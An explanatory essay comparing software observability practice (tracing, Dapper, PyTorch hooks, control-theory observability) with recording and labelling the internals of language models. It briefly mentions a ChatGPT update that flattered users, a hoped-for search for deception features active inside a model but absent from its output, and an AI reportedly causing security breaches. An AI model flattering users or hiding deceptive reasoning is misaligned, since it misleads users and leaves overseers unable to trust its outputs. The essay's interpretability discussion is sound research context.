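# Software Observability as an Analogy for Inspecting Neural Networks

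## What observability means in software and how the word reached neural networks

In software engineering, observability is how well engineers can work out what is happening inside a running system from the data it emits. The engineer Rudolf Kálmán coined the term in 1960 for control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems, where it measures how well someone can infer a system's internal states from its outputs. Programmers adopted it in the 2010s, when older ways of finding faults were no longer adequate for large websites. More recently, researchers in interpretability, the study of the insides of neural networks, have borrowed it from programmers, along with related terms such as debugger, trace and dashboard.

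These words come from systems that people wrote. A programmer gives each component of a program a name, a boundary and a purpose, which together make up its designed semantics. An engineer looking for a fault relies on all three. Training doesn't explicitly give the parts of a neural network any of them. How well software methods carry over to neural networks therefore depends on how much of their usefulness comes from designed semantics.

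### One slow request

Suppose a shopper on a retail website presses "pay" and waits nine seconds for a page that usually appears in half a second. The page depends on several separate programs, called services. One checks the shopper's account, another checks the stock, another charges the card, and most of them query a database. To find out what caused the delay, engineers look at telemetry, the data a running system sends out about itself.

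A log is a series of time-stamped messages that programmers have the code write when certain events occur. The card service might log that it failed to reach its database and tried again. Logs can be very specific, but the lines about this one request are scattered across several services and mixed with lines about other requests.

A metric is a single number measured over time, such as requests per second or average response time. A dashboard is a screen of charts of these metrics, which somebody chose in advance. Metrics take up little storage and are easy to chart, but one shopper's nine-second wait can't be seen in an average over thousands of requests.

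A trace follows a single request. The first service gives the request a unique identifier, and every service passes that identifier on when it calls the next. Each unit of work is recorded as a span, which has a name, a start time, a duration and a reference to the span that called it. The shopper's trace might show that the request took nine seconds, including 8.7 seconds in a span named "charge card", and that a database query within that span took 8.5 seconds.

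A debugger halts a program at a line the programmer picks, displays the current values of its variables and lets the programmer advance one step at a time. This gives a close view of the program, but the programmer has to know which program to halt. In "What Is Observability?", the first chapter of their 2022 O'Reilly book *Observability Engineering*, Charity Majors, Liz Fong-Jones and George Miranda write that a request in a modern system may make 20 to 30 hops between services, and that the hardest part of debugging is now finding where the faulty code is. Majors, a co-founder of the tools company Honeycomb, had already written in its 2021 retrospective, *Observability*, that engineers use observability to work out where to look, and debug the code afterwards.

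All this telemetry exists because somebody wrote or installed code to produce it. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that maintains common standards for telemetry, states that application code must emit traces, metrics and logs before anyone can ask questions about the system from outside. Programmers also wrote the names in the shopper's trace, such as "charge card" for one of the spans.

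### Monitoring and observability

Monitoring means watching chosen signals for failures that someone anticipated. The shop's team might set an alert for an average response time above one second. If one request in fifty thousand takes nine seconds, the average barely changes and no alert fires.

In the O'Reilly chapter, Majors, Fong-Jones and Miranda define observability more strictly. They call a system observable if engineers can explain any state it gets into, however strange or unforeseen, without first releasing new code to investigate it. The condition about new code matters most, because engineers who need an extra metric to investigate a fault must guess what to measure, release the change and then wait for the fault to happen again. In an observable system, the stored data already hold enough context for engineers to answer questions that nobody planned to ask.

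For the shop, that would mean keeping one wide record for every request, with hundreds of fields, including the user, the host machine, the version of the code, and the bank that issued the card. An engineer could then compare the slow requests with the fast ones and find that nearly all the slow ones involve one bank and yesterday's release of the card service, a combination nobody would have built a dashboard for. This requires data with high dimensionality, meaning many fields per record, and high cardinality, meaning fields with many distinct values, such as user identifiers. Metrics systems handle high cardinality poorly, and the three authors write that a few hundred host names are enough to hit the limits.

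They also complain that vendors use the word as a synonym for telemetry. Vendors describe observability as "three pillars" (metrics, logs and traces), which are the products they already had. They admit that they are vendors themselves, so they too have an interest in how the word is defined. Others shared their suspicion. Majors's retrospective quotes a 2021 summary of learning trends by the publisher O'Reilly, in which observability grew by 128% and monitoring by 9%, and whose writers thought the shift "largely cosmetic". Majors added that every other day there was news of funding for another "observability for x" startup.

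Some practitioners distinguish monitoring from observability less sharply. Cindy Sridharan's *Monitoring and Observability* (O'Reilly, 2018) describes the two as complementary, with observability as the larger category that contains monitoring. By March 2024, Majors had tired of the dispute and settled for calling observability "a property of complex systems, just like reliability or performance" in *Is It Already Time To Version Observability?* (Majors, 2024).

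The choice of definition matters a lot for neural networks. Whoever runs a network can save every number it computes, so if observability only means telemetry, achieving it takes almost no extra work. But if it means being able to explain a state that nobody foresaw, the saved numbers are only a starting point and most of the work remains.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of these networks are transformers, the design behind today's main language models. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds to them. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta whose weights anyone can download, has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers.

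Within each layer, attention heads move information between token positions. For each token, a head calculates how much weight to give each earlier token and copies in information in proportion to those weights. In "Greg is a nurse, and he", a head might bring information about Greg to the position of "he".

The layer's feed-forward part then works on each position separately. It consists of neurons. In the simplest version, a neuron multiplies each number in the token's vector by a weight, adds up the products and puts the sum through a fixed function:

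a = f(w · x)

Here x is the token's vector, w is the neuron's list of weights, and a is the neuron's activation for that token. In Llama and many other recent models, a neuron multiplies two such results. The neuron also has a second list of weights, which it scales by a and adds to the token's vector. A large activation therefore moves the vector far in one particular direction, while an activation of zero leaves it unchanged. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each layer, about 459,000 in all, and each produces an activation for every token. Researchers also use "activation" for the other numbers computed during a run, including the vectors that pass between layers.

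After the last layer, the network turns the final token's vector into a probability for each possible next token. The surrounding program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

Engineers write the program that carries out these multiplications, but the weights come from training, which starts with random values. The network predicts the next token in an enormous quantity of text, and an algorithm calculates which way a small change to each weight would have improved the prediction, then nudges the weight in that direction. After enough repetitions the model can summarise a contract, though no one has specified how. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, contrasts this with ordinary software in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He writes that a food-delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a person programmed it to, whereas generative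 models are "grown more than they are built". He borrowed the phrase from Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, who has elsewhere likened studying weights to reverse-engineering a compiled program.

Developers do choose the architecture, the broad type of training data and the training algorithm, as a footnote in Amodei's essay notes. These choices fix where each component sits and what kind of arithmetic it performs. A neuron therefore has an address, such as layer 12, neuron 4,301, but no descriptive label like "charge card".

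### LLM observability in industry

Companies that build applications on large language models (LLMs) also use the word observability, usually for monitoring calls to the model rather than inspecting its activations. Their tools treat the model like any other service. If the shop adds a chat assistant, each call to the model becomes a span in a trace, with a record of the prompt, output, response time, number of tokens and cost. Documentation from Grafana, which makes dashboard software, lists response times, error rates, token usage and costs, along with automated checks of the outputs for hallucination, toxicity and bias. A sample query from Datadog, a monitoring company, searches such traces for exchanges of at least 20 tokens that contain "purchase" but not "discount".

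Observability is now a mainstream software engineering practice. The second edition of *Observability Engineering*, announced in June 2026, is almost entirely rewritten and adds material on debugging LLM applications in production (Honeycomb, 2026).

Records of this kind can meet the strict definition of observability for the software around the model. They let an engineer find out which users got slow replies, or which change to a prompt doubled the bill. They help much less when the model itself is at fault. *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (Sisodia, 2026) points out that a model can produce fluent, well-formed text that is false, a failure with no counterpart in conventional software. Response time and error rate may look normal when this happens.

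Sisodia, an engineer at the software company Red Hat, divides AI observability into five layers: the model's internals, its stated confidence, its visible behaviour, the operation of the service, and hardware tracing. The internals are a separate layer because inspecting them requires direct access to the model's activations, which customers who only send prompts to somebody else's model do not have. Sisodia also argues that no existing system connects the layers, so an operator who sees a low confidence score cannot tell whether the question was hard or the machine was short of memory. The comparison behind this claim covers only five research projects and Sisodia's own tool, so it is weak evidence that no such system exists.

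### Taking the word inside the model

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, applied the word to a model's internals when it launched in October 2024, calling its tool Monitor an "observability interface". Monitor lets a user see which neurons were most active as a model produced an answer, and change them. It relied on a companion project, *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which published machine-written descriptions of every neuron in a version of Llama-3.1-8B.

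In their launch letter, Transluce's founders describe the raw material as "megabytes of arbitrary floating-point numbers" and propose using AI agents to explain it. They also hope to let users search by "observability states", for example to find cases where features related to deception are active inside the model but absent from its output. A feature is a direction in activation space that researchers take to stand for one concept. This kind of search is close to the open-ended querying that Majors and co-authors have in mind. But the engineer at the shop can trust the field that holds the card's bank because a programmer wrote the code that fills it in, while someone has to establish that a feature tracks deception before anyone can use it to search for deception.

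The company Goodfire makes the strongest claims for the analogy. Its stated goal is AI that can be "understood, debugged, and shaped like software". In April 2026 it released a product called Silico, which it markets on a page headed *Build AI models the way you write software*. Goodfire claims that customers can debug a model's failures and run a "health check" that finds problems such as undertraining before they affect performance. The page gives no measurements to support either claim.

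Eric Ho of Goodfire had argued the case at more length the year before, in *On Optimism for Interpretability*. Ho wants tools that resemble debuggers and stack traces (a stack trace lists the function calls in progress when a program failed). Ho also wants a way to compare two versions of a model, like the command "git diff", which lists the lines that differ between two versions of a program. Ho's main example is an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI's expert testers had felt before the release that something was off, and Ho suggests that good interpretability tools might have let them trace that impression to a concrete change in the model. Ho says openly that engineers do not yet really have these abilities for neural networks, while the marketing for Silico is much less cautious.

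Such promises are commercially valuable. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'*, OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. Majors's worry about vendors who adopt a word before they have the capability it describes applies here as much as it did to website monitoring.

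Leonard Bereska, an interpretability researcher, objected to the engineering language in Will Douglas Heaven's April 2026 article for MIT Technology Review. In Bereska's view, Goodfire is adding "precision to the alchemy". Alchemists had procedures that sometimes worked but no sound theory of why. On this reading, Bereska accepts that the tools may be useful but denies that finer adjustments amount to engineering while the people making them still can't explain what the parts do.

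Ho's essay suggests a reply. Researchers can read every weight and activation in a model and repeat any experiment, which biologists cannot do with a living cell. Models also have structure that people recognise. Goodfire recovered species' places on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a genomics model, and other researchers found that language models represent numbers along helices and add them by a kind of rotation. The field is also small. Ho guesses that it has fewer than 150 full-time researchers, so modest results so far need not mean that the problem is intractable.

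The argument from access is correct, but it concerns recording, and Bereska's complaint is about understanding. Ho writes that whatever happens in a model is "fully observable if we just knew how to look". A system that nobody knows how to look at is not yet observable by the definition in *Observability Engineering*. The structural findings answer Bereska better, because they can be checked against independent facts from biology and arithmetic. But they are selected successes, and they don't show how much of a model can be explained in the same way. Ho concedes that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour researchers can ultimately explain. Goodfire has since made a broader claim. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that individual neurons are "concisely describable", which would bear strongly on whether a network's parts can have dependable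 names.

Amodei prefers a medical comparison and hopes for an "MRI for AI". A doctor reads a scan of an organ that nobody designed, using knowledge of anatomy that came from studying bodies. Unlike the comparison to a debugger, this one does not imply that the search will end at a readable line of code. In 2025 Amodei bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced models within five to ten years.

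## Recording what happens inside a model

In control theory, observability has an exact test. The test covers linear systems, in which each number in the next state is a weighted sum of the numbers in the current state. If the state x has n numbers, a matrix A produces the next state and a matrix C produces the measurement y, which may show only part of the state:

x(k+1) = A x(k)

y(k) = C x(k)

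Kálmán called such a system "completely observable" in *On the General Theory of Control Systems* if someone can work out every number in the state from measurements taken over a finite time. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese give the usual test in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*. The test stacks C, CA, CA², …, CAⁿ⁻¹ into one matrix, and the system is observable exactly when this matrix has rank n, meaning that n of its rows are linearly independent. The first measurement equals C times the starting state, the second equals CA times the starting state, and so on, so full rank gives enough independent equations to solve for all n unknowns.

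Take a car on a straight road with a position sensor but no speedometer. Its state is (position, velocity), and each second the position grows by the velocity. With a semicolon between rows, that gives:

A = [1 1; 0 1], C = [1 0], CA = [1 1]

The stacked matrix is [1 0; 1 1], which has rank 2, so the car passes the rank test. If the sensor reads 40 metres and then 65 metres, the velocity must be 25 metres per second, although the sensor doesn't measure velocity.

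If A is instead the identity matrix, [1 0; 0 1], the state stays the same from one second to the next. CA is again [1 0], so the stacked matrix has rank 1 and the system is unobservable. The state could describe a parked car, with its position as the first number and the fuel in its tank as the second. Every reading gives the same position, and waiting doesn't help, because anything hidden for n steps stays hidden forever. The timing of measurements can also matter. Dahleh and colleagues describe an oscillating particle whose position is measured once every half-period. The velocity contributes nothing to the reading at those moments, so the system is unobservable, but measuring at a different interval would reveal the velocity.

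### With the weights and without them

The test is useful when a system has fewer sensors than variables. Someone who runs a neural network on their own machine effectively has a sensor on every variable, so C is the identity matrix, which has full rank from the first measurement. A transformer isn't linear, so it has no matrix A, but the state doesn't need to be inferred when all of it can be read directly. Any network is therefore observable, by Kálmán's standard, to anyone who has its weights.

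This result is much weaker than it sounds. The rank test shows only whether the variables' values can be recovered, and it assumes their meanings are already known. The engineer with the car knew beforehand that the second number was a velocity in metres per second, but an engineer who reads neuron 4,301 in layer 12 gets only the value.

Customers who use a model through an API see only the text they send and the text they get back. Kálmán (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, showed that the relation between a linear system's inputs and outputs determines only the part of the system that the inputs can influence and the outputs reveal. Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, studied whether an observer can determine a language model's internal state from its text. A model's weights and input text determine its activations,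 so if the observer can see all the text, only one sequence of activations is consistent with it. If the provider puts a hidden system prompt (standing instructions) before the user's text, several different internal sequences can lead to the same visible output. Even when all the text is visible, a customer would need the weights to compute the activations.

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, measured some of what the customer loses. They asked models from four families how confident they were in their answers, and the models reported more confidence in fabrications than in correct answers. Stated confidence scored between 0.28 and 0.36 at separating the two, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Combinations of text features, such as length and hedging, never scored above 0.70. The spread of the model's next-token probabilities, which a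 customer can estimate if the API returns them, scored 0.757. The gain is modest, but it requires only a little telemetry. Mason and Anand write that the industry is moving towards returning less telemetry.

### Dapper and the cost of tracing

Conventional software also has more internal state than anyone can practically record. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes how Google's engineers dealt with this in their tracing system. A single web search could involve thousands of machines and services written by many different teams. The engineers wanted to trace nearly all of the system continuously, because unusual behaviour is often hard or impossible to reproduce.

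Almost all of Google's programs used the same few libraries for running threads, scheduling deferred work and calling programs on other machines. The engineers instrumented those libraries instead of asking every team to add tracing code. The libraries then passed the trace identifier along and recorded the start and end of each span. The core instrumentation took fewer than 1,000 lines of C++ and fewer than 800 of Java. Out of thousands of applications, 73 needed some manual work to keep a trace from breaking. Programmers could also add their own annotations.

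Creating and closing a span took about 200 nanoseconds. Writing the records to disk took longer, and on a busy service the overhead added up. When the engineers traced every request on a web search cluster, average latency rose by 16.3%. The increase was 9.4% when they traced one request in two, and 2.1% at one in sixteen. At one in 1,024 the difference was −0.2%, within the measurement error of 2.5%. Throughput fell by only 1.5% even with every request traced.

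The first production version therefore kept about one trace in 1,024. Sigelman and colleagues argue that this loses little on a busy service, where any pattern worth noticing will occur thousands of times. But it works poorly for a small service with a rare fault. If one in fifty thousand of the shop's requests took nine seconds, Dapper would record one of these slow requests about every 51 million requests, so a shop with a million requests a day would wait about seven weeks for a single example. Google was already replacing the fixed rate with an adaptive one, which records a larger share of requests when traffic is light.

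### Hooks

Most language models run on PyTorch, a library in which programmers assemble a network from modules, such as attention blocks, feed-forward blocks or whole layers. A forward hook is a function that PyTorch calls each time a module has computed its output. The hook receives the module, its input and its output. It can save a copy of the output or return a different value, which PyTorch then uses in place of the original.

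Like Dapper, hooks save work because one mechanism in a shared library serves every model built on it. They also depend, as Dapper does, on parts of the software that programmers defined and named, because they attach at the boundaries of modules. The software analogy holds well for recording because recording requires knowing only where a number comes from.

Research libraries make hooks more convenient. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes two of the best known. TransformerLens reimplements many model architectures with a named hook point at each place researchers might want to inspect. NNsight lets researchers write ordinary-looking Python that reads or changes values inside a model, and can run that code on models hosted elsewhere. Both libraries suit experiments better than live traffic.

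Live traffic makes it hard to match recorded data to individual requests. Serving engines such as the widely used, open-source vLLM save time by processing tokens from many users in one batch. The mix changes at every step, and no row of numbers in the batch is labeled with the request it belongs to. Khatri's library uses the scheduler's records to match rows to requests at each step. Dapper avoided this work by attaching an identifier to every request.

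The second difficulty is speed. Producing a token takes many very short operations on the graphics processor (GPU), and if the main processor launches them one at a time, launching takes up much of the time. *Foundry* (2026) explains that engines therefore record the whole sequence once, as a CUDA graph, and replay it with a single command. A hook written in Python runs on the main processor and isn't part of the recording, so the replay skips it. To use such hooks, an operator has to turn CUDA graphs off.

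### DMI-Lib, step by step

Yu, Xiong and colleagues at the University of Maryland built DMI-Lib, a recorder that works with these optimisations. They describe it in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, published in May 2026. DMI-Lib moves data in three stages.

1. A programmer adds a hook point to the model's code, which takes two lines. It can go anywhere, including between two operations inside a module. When the computation reaches it, the GPU copies the numbers at that point and carries on with the originals. The copy is itself a GPU operation, so it becomes part of the CUDA graph and the replay includes it.
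2. The copy goes into a ring buffer, a fixed block of GPU memory that the program fills from start to end and then reuses from the start. A second, much smaller ring holds a note for each copy, giving its position, its length and whether it is ready. The main processor can check these notes cheaply without interrupting the GPU.
3. A separate thread on the main processor watches for finished copies and moves them out in batches while the GPU works on the next tokens. It then matches each copy with the request, token range and hook it came from. The program had listed these details in advance, because it knew which hooks would fire and in what order. The result goes into a database.

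Dapper also writes its records locally, and a separate process collects them later. In both systems, the work being recorded doesn't wait for the recording to reach storage.

Yu and colleagues tested DMI-Lib on three models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. On stored batches of requests with seven hooks in every layer, it increased running time by 0.4% to 6.8%. Ordinary PyTorch hooks at the same places added 34% to 60%, and NNsight added 54% to 71%. With live requests arriving at a moderate rate, DMI-Lib's overhead averaged about 6%. The ring buffer accounts for much of the advantage. When the team removed it on a smaller model, the overhead of generating a token rose from 5% to 64%.

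The developers made these comparisons themselves, and one is out of date. They found the first version of vLLM Hook, a plug-in from IBM, unusable on live traffic because the first token took 10 to 15 times as long to arrive. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later release, from November, that also builds its recording into the CUDA graph by default, but it still advises users to record as few internal values as they can.

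### Nearly a megabyte per token

That advice follows from the volume of data. At two bytes each, the activations of Llama-3.1-8B's 458,752 neurons take up 917,504 bytes, or about 0.9 MB, per token. An average Dapper span took up 426 bytes, so the neuron activations for one token take as much space as about 2,150 spans. A 500-token answer produces about 460 MB. In 2010 Google's production clusters generated a little over a terabyte of sampled traces a day, roughly as much data as the neuron activations for 2,200 such answers.

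Besides neurons, a recording can include the weights that attention heads give to earlier tokens, which take up more room as a text gets longer. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, so the thousandth token in a text has about a million of these weights.

Spans are small because people chose what to put in them. Dapper's engineers, for instance, left out the content of messages between services to protect privacy. Nobody can yet choose what to record from a network in the same way, because nobody knows in advance which of the 458,752 numbers will matter. Every number in a recording of activations also derives from what the user wrote, so there is no separate content to leave out.

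The link between the GPU and the rest of the machine sets a hard limit on how fast recorded data can leave the GPU. When Yu and colleagues switched on all 325 hooks in one model, including those for attention weights, and fed it prompts as fast as it could process them, the run took roughly seven to eight times as long as normal. A larger ring buffer only delayed the slowdown. Their remedies resemble Google's. An operator can switch off some hooks before the run, or let DMI-Lib skip some requests when the buffer fills. In one overloaded test, skipping requests cut the overhead from 692% to 56%.

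Khatri measured the same trade-off on a small scale, running GPT-2 on a laptop with a deliberately slow program reading the activations. Text generation kept its normal speed when the recorder could discard data, but about half the activations were lost. When the recorder had to keep everything, generation ran at less than half its normal speed.

One large advantage of networks is that engineers can often recompute activations from saved text instead of recording them during generation. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), a study of how models decide whether to use a tool, used this method. The researchers first generated answers at full speed and saved only the text. They then passed each complete text through the model again with forward hooks attached, and read the activations at the few positions they needed. One pass is enough because the computation at each token depends only on that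 token and the ones before it.

Someone with a network's weights and the text it processed can add a missing hook afterwards and run the same input again. They can therefore store a few bytes of text per token instead of a megabyte of activations. Google's engineers couldn't reproduce a slow search this way because it depended on the state of thousands of machines at that moment, so a website must store its wide records beforehand to meet the strict definition of observability. API customers can't rerun a model with added hooks, and a rerun comes too late to stop an answer while the model is still writing it. Probes on live traffic are used for that purpose.

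### When recording changes the result

A hook can alter the computation it records, even if it returns its input unchanged. To save time, compilers fuse several operations into one and keep the intermediate values at high precision inside the processor. A hook between two of those operations forces the processor to write the intermediate value to memory, rounding it to the coarser format the model uses to store numbers, usually 16-bit bf16.

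For example, bf16 can represent 1 and about 1.008 but nothing in between. Suppose an intermediate value is 1.003 and the next operation multiplies it by 100. If the two operations are fused, the result is 100.3, which bf16 stores as 100.5. If a hook sits between them, 1.003 rounds to 1 before the multiplication, and the result is 100.

Yu and colleagues tested whether hooks change the output of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. Most of their hook points left the output bit-for-bit identical. Hooks on the queries and keys, the vectors an attention head uses to calculate its weights, changed the output in bf16 but not in 32-bit arithmetic. The differences are small, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied, and everything after that token may then differ too.

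The same effect limits how exact a rerun can be. *What Sets the Serving Speed of Looped Language Models?* (2026) describes a normalisation step that PyTorch runs as eight GPU operations. A faster single-operation version gave slightly different results because it added numbers in a different order and its compiler rounded at different points. The developers had to insert special instructions to make the results match exactly. A researcher who generates text in a fast engine and recovers the activations in plain PyTorch should expect only close approximations of the original values.

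Programmers have long had the problem that a debugger can change the behavior they want to observe. Halting one thread changes the order in which a program's parts run, so a fault that depends on timing can disappear during debugging. Dapper's designers faced a similar problem when they considered sending trace data inside the replies that services send each other. Those replies were often smaller than 10 kilobytes, while a trace could contain thousands of spans. The designers sent the trace data separately because it would otherwise have swamped the network traffic that engineers wanted to measure.

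Some values are never written to memory. Fast attention software computes the attention weights in small blocks and discards them as it goes, so a hook cannot copy them. Ko and colleagues save the queries and keys and recalculate the attention weights afterwards. To look at attention patterns, Yu and colleagues switched to a slower method that stores the attention weights. People who have the model's weights can still obtain every value, but sometimes only by running different code than their users do.

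A recorder can also copy the wrong numbers without any sign of an error. Researchers often want the residual stream, the running vector for each token that every layer adds to. In vLLM's version of Llama, each layer's last addition is delayed until the start of the next layer to save time, and each layer returns two values instead of one. Khatri found that a simple hook would take the first value, which is the output of the feed-forward block alone. That output has the right shape and comes from the right layer, but a probe trained on the residual stream would be given a different quantity from the one it was trained on. Khatri's library adds the two values, and a test checks that the result agrees with a second implementation to within one part in a thousand.

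## Names and purposes: given by programmers in software, inferred for neurons

Recording a number requires only knowing where it comes from, but to use the recording, an engineer also has to know what the number stands for. In software, most of that knowledge comes from the people who wrote the program.

In Dapper, Google's tracing system, each span has a name, and programmers can also add notes to it, called annotations, with a single line of code. A service might record "cache hit" when it finds an answer already in storage and "cache miss" when it doesn't. Sigelman and colleagues report that 70% of spans and 90% of traces had at least one annotation from an application's programmers. Only 109 of thousands of applications had added custom annotations to show what happened within their spans, so a few busy, shared programs probably account for most of the total. In Google's Bigtable database,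 for example, a line of code written once marks every request with the name of the table it uses.

The code also ties each annotation to the event it describes. The program records "cache miss" because it looked in the cache and found nothing. A programmer could swap the "cache hit" and "cache miss" messages, but a colleague could find the mistake by reading the code.

Programmers also decide where one component ends and another begins. If a trace shows 8.7 seconds inside "charge card", engineers can attribute the delay to the card service and assign it to the team that maintains that service, because other services are supposed to affect the card service only by sending it requests.

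Purposes matter most when engineers judge what they see. One Google team used Dapper while rebuilding a service that checks new advertisements against policy. Its database had read-only copies, which took few resources to query, and master copies, which also accepted changes and took more. In the traces, the team found a number of queries going to the masters needlessly. Dapper could record where a query went, but to judge it needless, the team had to know what each copy was for. They knew because engineers had made the copies for those purposes.

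A neuron is a distinct unit in the sense that it has its own weights and a single activation, but it may do one job, several jobs or part of one. Researchers have to find out which and supply the name themselves.

### How a neuron gets a label

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI set out the standard procedure in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023) and applied it to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model.

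1. They ran a large amount of text through the network and kept the passages on which a neuron's activation was highest, along with its activation at every token.
2. They gave some of these passages to a stronger model, GPT-4, which proposed a short description.
3. They gave GPT-4 the description and some further passages without the activations, and had it predict the activation at every token.
4. They scored the label by the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. A perfect label scores 1 and a useless one about 0.

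Suppose a neuron fires on "March" in "sales fell in March", and GPT-4 proposes the label "names of months". Predictions based on the label match the neuron's activations, so the label scores well. If the neuron also fires on "march" in "the soldiers march north", the label is wrong about that sentence, but the score falls only if the test includes a sentence like it.

Most of the scores were poor. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that about 1.7% of the neurons counted as interpretable by the project's most generous measure. But a low score is ambiguous, because the neuron may have no simple description, GPT-4 may have missed the right one, or GPT-4 may have found it and then predicted badly from it.

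High-scoring labels were also unreliable. Huang, Geiger and colleagues examined labels from this project in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They treated each label as a claim that the neuron fires on every text about the concept and on no others, then looked for counterexamples. A neuron can respond reliably to months without affecting what the model writes about months, so they also copied the neuron's activation from one run into another to see whether the output changed as the label implied. Even the most confident labels had high error rates, and their neurons had little or no such effect on the output.

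Transluce made the procedure much cheaper in 2024 by training small open models to write the descriptions and score them. Its pipeline generates several candidate labels and keeps the best. It also labels a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, because neurons in Llama can have either sign, with opposite effects. But these labels still describe the texts on which a neuron is active, which may have little to do with what the neuron does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B. Neuron 2,760 in layer 28 pushes the model towards the token "John" in one prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and another about the author of the fourth Gospel. Transluce's label for the neuron doesn't mention John.

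The best recent scores come from Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire, who had AI agents run experiments on each neuron before describing it. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Many of the neurons in such a model are in groups called experts, and a component called a router picks a few experts for each token.

A judge model given a neuron's label was 95% accurate at telling random text from passages where the neuron fired. The team also tested the labels by ablating neurons, or removing their contribution, which made the model's predictions worse. Putting back activations simulated from the label alone undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. The agents also used the labels to write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

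These tests are much more demanding than a correlation on selected passages, but the 95% is weaker evidence than it looks because random text is easy to tell apart from text that excites a neuron. If a neuron responded to Colorado and its label said "American states", a judge would still get nearly every case right. The simulation result is better evidence, because a vague label would restore little, but it holds only for strong activations. Tigges and colleagues argue that strong activations are the ones that matter. A neuron has most of its influence when its activation is among its top or bottom 3%, and setting the weakest 92.2% of expert activations to zero raised the model's average prediction error by 2.9%.

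### More concepts than neurons

When the OpenAI labels scored badly, most researchers blamed the neurons. They already knew of polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The most famous one, in the image model InceptionV1, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) described a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, and concluded that the individual neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding".

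The leading explanation was superposition. A network may need to represent more concepts than it has neurons. It can do so by representing each concept as a direction in activation space that involves several neurons, although the directions then interfere with each other to some extent.

Two neurons can hold three concepts this way. Let concept A correspond to the activations (1, 0), B to (−0.5, 0.87) and C to (−0.5, −0.87), so that the three directions are as far apart as a plane allows. To read how strongly a concept is present, the next layer multiplies each activation by the matching component of that concept's direction and adds the results. If only B is present, the reading for B is 1 and the readings for A and C are −0.5. The network can treat negative readings as zero, so it recovers B exactly. If B and C are both present, the activations add up to (−1, 0), and the readings for B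 and C fall to 0.5 each. The scheme therefore works well as long as few concepts are present at once. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for vastly more directions than dimensions, with only slight interference between them.

The first neuron in this example responds to A, B and C, so a researcher can't give it a sensible label. The network still represents these concepts, but they don't correspond one-to-one with neurons.

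A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding those directions. It is a second network, trained to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

f = ReLU(W x + b)

x̂ = D f + c

Here x is the vector of activations and f is a much longer list of feature strengths. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimize the squared difference between x and x̂ plus a constant times the sum of the numbers in f. The penalty on f pushes most of its entries to zero, so each x has to be reconstructed from a handful of features.

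Anthropic broke a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features this way in 2023. According to Cammarata, a human rater gave the median neuron 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The features scored far better on the same scale. Researchers label both features and neurons from the texts that activate them most.

Sparse autoencoders replace one uncertainty with another, because the boundaries between features depend partly on the size of the dictionary, which the researcher chooses and which isn't a property of the model. A larger dictionary often splits one feature into several narrower ones. The reconstruction is also imperfect, and whatever it leaves out gets no label. Researchers have also trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, and found that the usual summary scores often couldn't show whether features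 came from anything a network had learned, although some features of trained networks clearly did.

A direction may also mean different things at different strengths. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) tested this by steering, which means changing activations during a run to change behaviour. Hewitt trained one vector that steered a model towards four tasks when added at four strengths. Two other vectors each steered well for one task, but their sum steered for an unrelated third task. The experiment shows that a label such as "deception" can be correct for a direction at one strength and wrong at another. It doesn't show that ordinary features behave this way, because Hewitt searched for vectors with these properties.

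### A compiled program without variable names

Chris Olah drew the fullest comparison between a network and a program in his 2022 essay *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. A compiler turns the source code a programmer writes into a binary, a file of instructions for the processor. Olah compares the weights to the binary, the architecture to the processor that runs it, the activations to the computer's memory, and a neuron or feature to a variable.

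People may be able to understand a language model even though they can test only a tiny fraction of its possible inputs. An operating system also has too many possible inputs to test, yet reverse engineers come to understand binaries because the code is a finite description of what the program does on every input. A network's weights are also a finite description of what it does, if people can learn to read them.

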